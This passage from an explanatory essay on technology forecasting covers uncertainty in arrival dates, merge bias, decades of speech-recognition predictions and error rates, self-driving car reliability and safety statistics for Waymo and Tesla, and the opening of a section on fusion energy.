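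They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged this from the complete records, which nobody forecasting at the time could have seen. The test therefore measures timing errors well for technologies that did get cheaper, but it leaves out most of the cases in which a forecaster would have got the direction wrong.

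Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had noisier yearly changes, with noise of roughly 2 percentage points plus three-quarters of the rate of improvement. For the pruning machine, with its g of 0.336, that comes to about 0.28. Suppose the forecaster has the threshold exactly right and uses 15 past yearly changes. After 13.7 years, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.28 × √(13.7 + 13.7²/15), or 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, so the machine could easily be four times better or worse than forecast.

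Setting the trend and its variance against the threshold gives the chance that the machine is good enough by any given year:

| Yearly noise | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the plain formula | 9.5 years | 13.7 years | 21.4 years |
| With the variance doubled, as the hindcasts suggest | 8.3 years | 13.7 years | 26.7 years |

The errors in the date are asymmetrical, even though the errors in the level were symmetrical. In the first row, the 10% date is about four years before the middle one, and the 90% date is almost eight years after it. This asymmetry comes from dividing by g. If the true rate is 0.1 higher than the forecaster thinks, the machine arrives about three years early, but if it is 0.1 lower, the machine arrives almost six years late. The delay grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, but the machine can't arrive before today.

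This forecaster would pass the 30 per cent rule about two times in three with the plain formula and about half the time with the variance doubled. Mullins's quantitative trend forecasts also passed about half the time. The match is partly luck, since those forecasts covered many subjects besides technology, but a pass rate of about half need not mean the forecasters were careless.

### Several requirements at once

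Few technologies depend on a single number. Before owners buy the pruning machine, it may also have to be cheap enough, work in the rain, run all day on one battery and satisfy an insurer. Suppose that each of these five requirements has an 80% chance of being met by 2040. If they are independent, the chance that all five are met is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If a machine has five independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met by 2040, a forecaster who asks a specialist about each one will hear "probably by 2040" five times, and might well report that the machine will probably be ready by then. But the chance that all five will be met is only about 33%. For the machine to have an 80% chance, each requirement would need a chance of nearly 96%.

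Project planners call this problem merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a building that can open only after tests of its wiring and its plumbing. If each test independently has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. Adding a third such test, for the heating, lowers the chance to 22%. GAO also describes the 2011 schedule for a Coast Guard ship, in which a single delivery milestone depended on 57 preceding tasks. Even if each task had been 99% likely to finish on time, independent of the rest, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance of being met on time.

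Real requirements are seldom independent. They may share a budget, for instance. Suppose the pruning project is equally likely to be well or poorly funded, and each requirement has a 95% chance of being ready by 2040 if the project is well funded and a 65% chance if it is poorly funded. Each requirement still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are ready rises from 33% to 44%, because the failures now tend to happen together. If a single cause decided all five, the chance would be 80%.

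Dependence between requirements can also lower the joint probability. When five teams compete for the same engineers, speeding up one slows another. In the worst case, exactly one team always misses the 2040 date, and each team is equally likely to be the one that does. Every requirement then has an 80% chance of being met by 2040, but the machine is never ready by then. The five separate estimates therefore show only that the joint probability is between 0 and 80%. To narrow that range, the forecaster has to find out what the requirements have in common.

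GAO recommends using simulation to estimate the finishing date. The planner draws a random duration for each task, works out when the project would finish, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of finishing dates. To account for a cause that several tasks share, such as the budget, the planner draws its value first and then draws task durations that depend on it.

The project can't finish until its slowest requirement is ready, however early the others are, and this shifts the whole distribution of finish dates later. Suppose all five requirements follow the plain formula's row in the table above, so that each has an even chance of being ready within 13.7 years. If they are independent, the chance that all five are ready by then is 3%. The chance reaches 10% at 15.2 years, 50% at 20.1 and 90% at 29.6. None of the five forecasts is biased, but anyone who takes 13.7 years as the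 date for the machine will probably be at least six years too early.

A long tail of late dates also makes it risky to forecast the single most likely year. In such a distribution, that year comes before the median, so the event is more likely to happen after it than before it. Mullins found an even split between early and late events, but this does not rule out a long late tail, because censoring excluded the latest events.

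## Speech recognition: steady progress towards a standard nobody had fixed

Researchers have measured decades of improvement in speech recognition, in which a computer turns speech into text. They still misjudged when it would be good enough for users, partly because nobody knew what score that would take.

The measure is the word error rate (WER). A scorer compares the computer's transcript with a person's and counts the substitutions (S), where the computer wrote a different word, the deletions (D), where it left a word out, and the insertions (I), where it added one. If the person's transcript has N words, the rate, as *Conversational Agents* (2022) defines it, is

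WER = (S + D + I) / N

Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, give the example of someone saying "I was at home" and the computer writing "He was at home". That is one substitution in four words, an error rate of 25%. "I was home", with one deletion, and "I was not at home", with one insertion, have the same error rate. The missing "at" would be harmless, but either of the other errors could mislead a police investigation.

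### Forecasts from 1960 to 2008

Laboratories had working systems early, and *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015) lists the best known. In 1952 Bell Labs built Audrey, which recognised digits from a single speaker. Ten years later IBM showed Shoebox, which recognised 16 words. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, which recognised 1,011, came out of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 1971 to 1976. Vocabulary had grown about a hundredfold in 24 years, but users needed more than a large vocabulary.

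Gordon Bell, later a prominent computer designer, left speech research in 1960 after one year because he expected useful progress to take another 20 years. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), he and a co-author judged that progress had taken almost twice as long as he had expected, so even his pessimistic forecast was too optimistic. They also predicted that by 2010 speech input and output would be available for everything with electronics in it, including toys and watches.

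Bill Gates of Microsoft predicted in *The Road Ahead* (1995) that computers would be able to decipher an arbitrary sentence "in the next 10 years", according to a passage in Elon University's database of predictions. In *Remarks by Bill Gates* (1997), he predicted that speech would become part of the PC's interface within five years, but admitted that progress had been disappointing. He said the demonstrations had been great ten years earlier, but nobody had put together a good system.

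In February 2008, Gates told an audience at Carnegie Mellon that Microsoft expected people to make more internet searches by speaking than by typing within five years, according to CBS News' *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards*. Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech* reported the same talk as a prediction that people would discard their keyboards within five years, a much bolder claim. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) complained that Gates had been saying this for years with few results.

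The three forecasts concern different events. One is about whether it is technically feasible for a computer to decipher a sentence. Another, that speech would become part of the interface, could be fulfilled by a menu option that few people used. Only the 2008 forecast required people to change their habits, and it failed. In 2015, two years after its deadline, speech researchers still expected it to take another ten years before people did most of their mobile phone searches by voice. When asked again in 2021, they expected it to take another 21 years.

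### Moore's surveys of speech researchers

Those answers come from the best record of how forecasts by people in a field have changed over time. Every six years since 1997, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield and colleagues have surveyed people attending a leading workshop on speech recognition. For each statement on a list, respondents write the year they expect it to come true, or "never". The latest survey was in 2021, and the next is due in 2027.

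*Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) describes the first survey. The 1997 workshop had 180 attendees, and just under half replied. It had been an exciting year, with the release in April of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial system for dictating continuous speech. Yet the answers were so discouraging that those present agreed not to publish them, because they feared how funding agencies would react.

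Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the median answers from all five rounds:

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| All 12 original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Share of "never" answers to those 12 | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
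| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Voice control is as common in cars as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

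In the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, the overall median predicted date moved 18 years later, so the researchers thought their goals were further away than in 1997, although error rates had been falling. Moore's first paper reported means, which hardly moved, because a single answer such as the year 5001 outweighs dozens of ordinary ones. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain so for the next 25.

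In 2021, respondents thought that dictation on PCs had arrived in 2020 and that voice recognition at home was about to arrive. The unpublished 1997 forecasts had predicted them for 2000 and 2007, so if the 2021 respondents were right, those forecasts were too optimistic by 20 and 15 years. The 2021 dates are only the opinion of 21 people, and each round had different respondents, so some of the change between rounds may come from who replied. The 2009 round found no link between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

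Inaccurate recognition doesn't explain every delay. In their 2016 paper on the first four rounds, Moore and Marxer quote respondents' reasons. For television captions, homes and cars, the obstacles were noise and people talking over one another. For flight bookings, travellers had found websites easier to use, so a lower error rate would not have made the forecast come true. In 2015, 41% of respondents thought that booking by voice would never become normal.

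### What an error rate means to a user

In *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, an undated Microsoft interview, Gates said error rates were coming "down, down, down, down" but had not reached the "magic threshold" at which speech beats the keyboard, and he found it hard to say when they would. The timing is hard to predict because the threshold differs between users and tasks.

Take a spoken command of 20 words and a word error rate of 5%, which sounds low. If each word independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole command is right is

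0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Nearly two in three commands contain a mistake. For 95% of commands to contain no mistakes, the word error rate would have to be about 0.26%, a twentieth of the rate that seemed low.

Real errors are not independent. Harrington and colleagues found long runs of them, including one in which the system left out about 50 words. Such runs help people who use short commands, because the same number of errors spoils fewer commands. If errors came in runs of three, about 70% of commands would be free of errors, which is still poor for a system that sends money or deletes files.

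Someone dictating a letter can tolerate more errors, but has to correct them. Suppose a user dictates 100 words a minute, roughly the speed Dragon NaturallySpeaking allowed, and takes ten seconds to correct each error. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 150 seconds to type 100 words, 90 seconds longer than dictating them, so dictation is faster if it makes fewer than nine errors, a rate of 9%. For someone who types 60 words a minute and takes 20 seconds over each correction, the threshold is 2%.

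That difference shifts the predicted date by many years. Harrington and colleagues put the error rates of the best systems in 2005 at around 20 to 30%, and the lowest error rate on a current public leaderboard at about 4.4%. Those figures come from different tests, but they suggest a fall of roughly 8% a year. At that rate, the arrival-time formula puts the fast typist's threshold 18 years after the slow typist's. A forecaster who knew the error rate and its trend exactly could still be wrong by that much about when "speech beats typing".

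Ten seconds per correction may also be too low an estimate, because the user has to notice the error first. Harrington and colleagues checked a current system's transcripts of speech by 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. About 88% of the substitutions lost the original meaning. More than a quarter of the substitutions lost the meaning but still made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The researchers, who are trained in phonetics, missed several errors on their first passes.

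Moore, Li and Liao surveyed the public for *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016) and found that most users still preferred typing to talking, citing concerns about privacy as well as accuracy.

### Human parity on a chosen test

In 2016 and 2017, research teams announced that their systems had reached "human parity". Microsoft's team made the claim for recorded telephone conversations. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, confirms that machines were making fewer errors than professional transcribers on two of the most studied tests. Yet the speech researchers whom Moore and Marxer surveyed in 2021 expected parity with the average transcriber in 2030. Both can be right, because the teams' claims applied to particular sets of recordings, while the survey statement did not specify any recordings.

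A speech recognition system can do very well on one kind of recording and badly on another. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems on several kinds of English speech. The average error rate was 4.1% on clean recordings of people reading aloud, 19.9% on ordinary conversation, 31.9% on conversation in an echoing room, and 87.6% on conversation with bursts of noise between the phrases. Utterances of fewer than six words, such as "stop" or "next", produced error rates of 39 to 74%, which is a problem for voice control. The best system got 18% of children's words wrong. People who transcribed samples from the same collection got 4.7% of words wrong, so the recordings were generally intelligible to humans.

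A forecaster who followed the error rates for speech read aloud would have concluded that the problem was almost solved, but the error rates for conversation were nearly five times as high. Researchers needed to concentrate on a few fixed tests so that they could compare systems. But the more they tuned their systems to those tests, the less reliably a better score predicted performance on other speech.

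Some of the latest gains may not reflect better recognition. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular test made from European Parliament speeches, whose official transcripts appear to get roughly 3% of the words wrong. For example, a speaker might say "Thank you, Mr President" where the transcript has only "Mr President". The highest-scoring open models tended to reproduce such mistakes, and sometimes supplied the right number after the researchers had silenced it in the recording. On other material, they mostly transcribed what was said. Their scores therefore overstated their ability, although they had not become worse at ordinary transcription.

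The remaining errors are also spread unevenly across accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank reliably in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. Because they chose the worst accent in each set, these figures show the worst case rather than what a typical speaker experiences.

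*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white American speakers across four companies' systems. The choice of system mattered even more than the speaker's race. Amazon's had a lower error rate for African American speakers (9%) than any of the other three had for white speakers.

Larger models may not close such gaps by themselves. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two regular features of that dialect, shortened word endings ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with these features did not consistently decrease. Speech recognition may therefore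 become good enough at different times for different speakers, which an average score does not show.

### The methods that made the forecasts come true

Computers can now transcribe arbitrary sentences, as Gates predicted, and people talk to devices at home, as the 1997 respondents expected. But speech has not replaced typing. Ray Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would produce most text by speaking, but the median answer in Moore and Marxer's 2021 round was 2050.

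The advances came largely from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on very large collections of examples. Hannun describes 2010 to 2020 as the decade of remarkable progress and says most people rarely used speech recognition before then. Few of the forecasters had expected deep learning to be the source. Gates's predictions gave dates but named no method. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) expected significant advances to come from research on phonetics, perception and linguistics, although the speech researcher Fred Jelinek had joked in 1985 that performance went up whenever the team fired a linguist.

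In his surveys, Moore asked when most systems would abandon hidden Markov models, a statistical technique for working out which sequence of sounds probably produced a recording. Most systems had relied on it since the 1980s. In 2003, 41% of respondents answered "never", and the median date was 2040. By 2021 nobody answered "never", and the median was 2025. Although the researchers surveyed in 2003 were too optimistic about products, they underestimated how soon the technique that made those products work would replace hidden Markov models.

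Their most pessimistic round was in 2009, a year before the decade of fastest progress began. The median predicted wait reached 19 years, and 28% of answers were "never".

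## Self-driving cars: rare situations and the cost of reliability

A driverless car has to be far more reliable than dictation software before anyone can use it, because a driving mistake can kill someone, while a wrong word in a dictated letter takes only a few seconds to correct. Engineers took much longer to approach that standard than their industry had predicted, and showing that a car has reached it can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

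### The executives' dates and Brooks's own

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that senior executives made about self-driving cars around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as much as seven years earlier. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counted none of the eighteen as having come true, either on time or late.

Brooks collected these predictions to show how strong the hype had been, so zero out of 18 doesn't measure the whole industry's success rate. The failures also weren't independent, because executives who had seen the same demonstrations could all make the same mistake.

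On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, which many readers thought very pessimistic, and he has scored them every year since. He expected a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points no earlier than 2021, and one that let passengers choose where to get in and out no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he noted that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". If 2032 is taken as the forecast date, the service arrived eight years early on a 14-year horizon, while the 30 per cent rule allows an error of only about four years.

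Brooks disputes that Waymo's service counts as self-driving. He argues that in 2018 the term meant that nobody outside the car helped to control it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents answer passengers' calls. Remote staff look through a car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to turn left instead of right. Gig workers use an app called Honk to find jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks also finds that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house.

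Whether the crews matter depends on what the forecast was for. Passengers who want a ride without a driver can get one, but investors who expected savings from removing the driver have to subtract the crews' wages. Brooks has not kept to one definition. In mid-2026 he decided to count services with remote help in a separate forecast about how many cities would have such taxis by 2028. That was generous, since it made that forecast easier to refute, but the same definition would make his 2032 forecast wrong.

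Brooks also forecasts that things will happen "no earlier than" a date, so he can be wrong only if they happen early, whereas the executives, who said "by" a date, can be wrong only if they happen late. He predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and he now calls the forecast "probably wildly optimistic", yet he scores it as correct. In a field where most things arrive late, a forecaster who gives only earliest dates will build up a good record without knowing when anything will happen.

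### How the long tail slows progress

In November 2025 a delivery truck stopped outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load on its rear lift sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks, who thought the car had not detected the man unloading, stood in its way each time. Eventually the car turned round, probably because a remote worker had told it to. Trucks, hills and long loads are all common, but a car might drive for years without meeting this combination.

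Situations like this make up the long tail. Each is rare, but together they are common enough to matter. To see how they slow progress, suppose that a car can't handle three groups of situations at first, and that engineers need 100 examples of each kind of situation to teach the car to handle it.

| Kinds of situation in the group | Each kind occurs once every | Some situation from the group occurs once every | Driving needed for 100 examples of each kind |
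|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 miles | 100 miles | 100,000 miles |
| 1,000 | 1 million miles | 1,000 miles | 100 million miles |
| 100,000 | 1 billion miles | 10,000 miles | 100 billion miles |

At the start, the car gets into difficulty about every 90 miles. After 100,000 miles of driving, the engineers have enough examples of the ten common kinds of situation, and the car goes about 900 miles between difficulties. The next tenfold improvement, to 10,000 miles, takes 100 million miles of driving, a thousand times as much, because the engineers have to collect examples of a thousand kinds of situation that each occur once in a million miles. A forecaster who saw the first improvement might expect the second too soon.

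Testing a self-driving car takes longer as the car becomes more reliable. A car that drives day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 600 miles a day. At first, it fails about every 100 miles, so testers see a failure every four hours and can soon tell whether a new version of the software is better. Once failures are 10,000 miles apart, the same car produces one about every 17 days, and testers need many failures to compare two versions.

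Real development is faster than this because companies add cars and because a car that has learned to handle one situation can often handle similar ones. The main uncertainty is how much this learning transfers, and people who have worked on the problem disagree about it.

### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had been a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and in Karpathy's experience every further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought his team had gained two or three nines in about five years, or roughly one every two years. At that pace, the schedule looks like this:

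| Works | Failures in 100,000 attempts | Years after the 90% demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10,000 | 0 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 4 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 6 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 8 |

The 90% system looks nearly finished, but it has only one of the five nines, and the other four take eight years. A demonstration can't reveal this. Someone who takes a single ride in the 90% car has nine chances in ten of seeing it drive perfectly, and would notice no difference between that ride and one in the 99.999% car. Karpathy made this mistake himself. In about 2014 a friend took him round Palo Alto in an early Waymo, the drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. (The first demonstrations were much older. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986.)

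If each nine takes two years, a forecaster who sets the required reliability three nines too low will be six years too early. The requirement is hard to set because it depends on which failures count. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives figures from Waymo's reports to California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026: 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles and 6.0 collisions per million miles. So about 99.5% of miles passed without a stop for help, which is two nines, and 99.9994% passed without a collision, which is five. Matching human drivers' record on deaths takes nearly eight nines per mile.

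Karpathy's rule is also more optimistic than the hypothetical car's schedule, in which each tenfold gain needed a thousand times as much driving. Both can hold only if engineers keep finding ways to learn more from each mile. Patel argued that current AI models give them a powerful way to do this, because general training teaches the models the basic perception and common sense that engineers spent much of the past decade teaching cars. Such a model might understand a stranger waving at traffic without having trained on that situation. Karpathy was not convinced that general training provides so much, since the models still make mistakes and have gaps. He also objected to Patel's saying that self-driving had taken a decade, because he did not consider it finished until people no longer need a driving licence, a much later milestone than a taxi service in a few cities.

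### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

The makers of a reliable self-driving car still have to show that it is reliable. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a car would have to drive to demonstrate this.

In 2013 American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, so that F is 0.0000000109 for human drivers. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and if miles are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is

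(1 − F)ⁿ

This falls as n rises. Testers can say with 95% confidence that a car is no more dangerous than a human driver once it has gone so far without a death that a car with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

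The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a car that causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe as human drivers would still fail about one time in four.

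Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer still. The second row of the table assumes that the car is 20% better and that the testers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Using deaths | Using reported injuries | Using reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a test without a single failure | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
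| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The columns for injuries and crashes show that testers can drive fewer miles if they use a proxy measure, a more common event that stands in for the rare one. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a test based on them needs about a seventieth of the driving. But the testers then have to assume that a car that injures fewer people also kills fewer. That is likely but not certain, since a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still make an occasional mistake at high speed.

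Simulation also reduces the driving needed, because engineers who have recorded one truck with an overhanging load can replay the scene thousands of times, with the load longer or the street narrower, instead of waiting for another such truck. This speeds up learning and testing, but only for situations that somebody has recorded or imagined, and the most troublesome rare situations are those nobody has thought of. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and several other methods, but still concluded that it might be impossible to establish a self-driving car's safety before the public starts using it.

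Their calculation also treats the car as if nothing were known about it beforehand and nothing changed during the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues responded to both points. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the researcher finds it more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to the confidence they already have, which can shorten the required distance. But a company that updates its software every few weeks may need to drive further, because it can't be sure that miles driven with an old version are evidence that the new one is safe.

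### Remote help and failures that happen together

Waymo's cars don't need to be as reliable because remote staff can help them. A car that can't handle a situation can stop and ask for help, so a gap in its abilities usually causes a delay rather than a crash. This let Waymo start a service while its cars were still many nines of reliability short of driving entirely alone. Karpathy says the person has moved to where passengers can't see them.

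In January 2026 Brooks wrote that companies did not advertise how often people intervened, but that it was believed to be every few miles. The California figure works out at one stop every 204 miles, or about four in every 100 rides. Brooks's rate was much too high, unless remote workers also give a lot of advice to cars that don't stop. Hubbard found the same rate in the second and third quarters of 2026, so the cars were not becoming more independent by this measure. Waymo's collisions per mile, however, fell by about 40% over the same period.

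Remote help works as long as cars need it at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and stopped Waymo cars blocked many intersections. Brooks quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came faster than the staff could answer them, cars waited in the road, and the company suspended its service in the area.

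In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car drives 12 miles an hour and needs help every 200 miles, the fleet makes 60 requests an hour. If the cars also pass 7,000 dark signals in ten hours and ask for help at one in five, they make another 140 requests an hour, more than tripling the workload for staff hired to handle the usual 60. Each dark signal was an easy problem that the cars had met before in smaller power cuts. The problem became serious because it affected the whole fleet at once, which could not have been predicted from an average rate per mile.

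Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would request confirmation less often. Brooks thinks the requests were a precaution from early testing that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it expanded.

Self-driving cars also encounter new rare situations on new kinds of road. Waymo stopped driving on freeways on 19 May 2026, which Brooks attributes to "a number of safety incidents". According to Hubbard, it resumed at the end of July and restored access gradually. A forecaster who had counted freeway driving as achieved would have had to withdraw that claim for more than two months.

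### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At about 3.9 million miles a week, they will have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in early July. Kalra and Paddock had called it impossible to drive that far before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo instead covered most of the distance while carrying paying passengers.

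Passing the test requires zero deaths as well as enough miles. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it can't show whether anyone died. At the national rate for human drivers, only about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

The record for serious injuries is much more informative. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Its cars had about three, a reduction of 95%. With so few crashes, luck could partly explain the result, but even if the true average were nine, the reduction would be about 85%. For crashes that caused any injury, the reduction was 82%. It was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

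The company calculated these figures itself, but other evidence supports them. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles, described in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than among human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06.

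The two studies must cover many of the same miles, so neither independently confirms the other. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

California's figure of 6.0 collisions per million miles is higher than both IIHS's 1.28 and the human rate because the regulator counts any contact, however slight. In about four in ten of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports to the federal government, neither vehicle's speed changed by even one mile an hour, and human drivers rarely report such bumps. The California figure is therefore useful for tracking Waymo's progress, but not for comparing its cars with human drivers.

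All these results apply only where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to Waymo's reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, so it can't show how safe the cars were on the freeways Waymo withdrew from in May.

### Tesla's dates and its present position

Tesla has a long record of missed dates. Brooks recalls that many buyers paid extra for software because they expected their own cars would soon work as driverless taxis. In 2024 Elon Musk, the chief executive, announced that the service would instead use a specially built vehicle, the Cybercab. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with only 10 to 12 cars, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and each had an employee in the front seat. That October Musk said that the fleet,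 which Brooks put at about 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. A month later he said it would only double. He also wanted the service to be operating in six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla reached none of them in time.

At the start of 2026 Brooks concluded that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered. This now looks too pessimistic. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be running without employees on board. In early September Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides without a safety monitor (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*).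 Three of the others, Miami, Dallas and Houston, were among the six that Musk had named for 2025. He had named them only months ahead, so the delay is a large error under the 30 per cent rule but a small one in years.

In October Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in one week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that these figures compare Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for the spring. Across the United States, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, about seven times the 558,000 miles Tesla drove in its best week.

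On 2 December Tesla announced that its cars had driven a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company did not say whether these include miles with an employee on board. Even if none of them do, the total is less than 4% of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths. It is enough for their simplest test for injuries, but the cars would pass only if they had gone 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone.

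## Fusion: dates that depended on money and unsolved engineering

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Physicists have been forecasting fusion power stations since the 1950s, and nobody has built one. Fusion researchers explain the delay by saying that governments never paid for the programme that the dates assumed, an explanation the car companies could hardly use.

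The best-known early forecast did not specify a budget. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy controllably within two decades. Under the 30 per cent rule, any date from 1969 to 1981 would count as correct. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that two experiments had produced over 10 million watts by the mid-1990s, though only for seconds at a time. Bhabha's forecast was about 20 years too early if that is what he meant, and 47 years too early if the reaction also had to release more energy than the experimenters put into the fuel.

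### Energy gain and the triple product

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At about 100 million degrees it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and its nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. Most experiments hold the plasma in place with magnets, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak.

The energy gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma:

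Q = fusion power / heating power

At a Q of 1, which physicists call breakeven, the two are equal. As Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain, Q depends on the plasma's density (n), its temperature (T) and its confinement time (τ), which measures how slowly heat leaks out. At the temperatures a reactor would use, the fusion power in each cubic metre grows roughly as n²T², while heat escapes at a rate proportional to nT/τ. Dividing the first by the second leaves

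n × T × τ

The triple product is a plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. A machine can make up for a thin plasma by holding the heat for longer, but the product has to reach a certain level before the plasma ignites, meaning that its own fusion reactions keep it hot.

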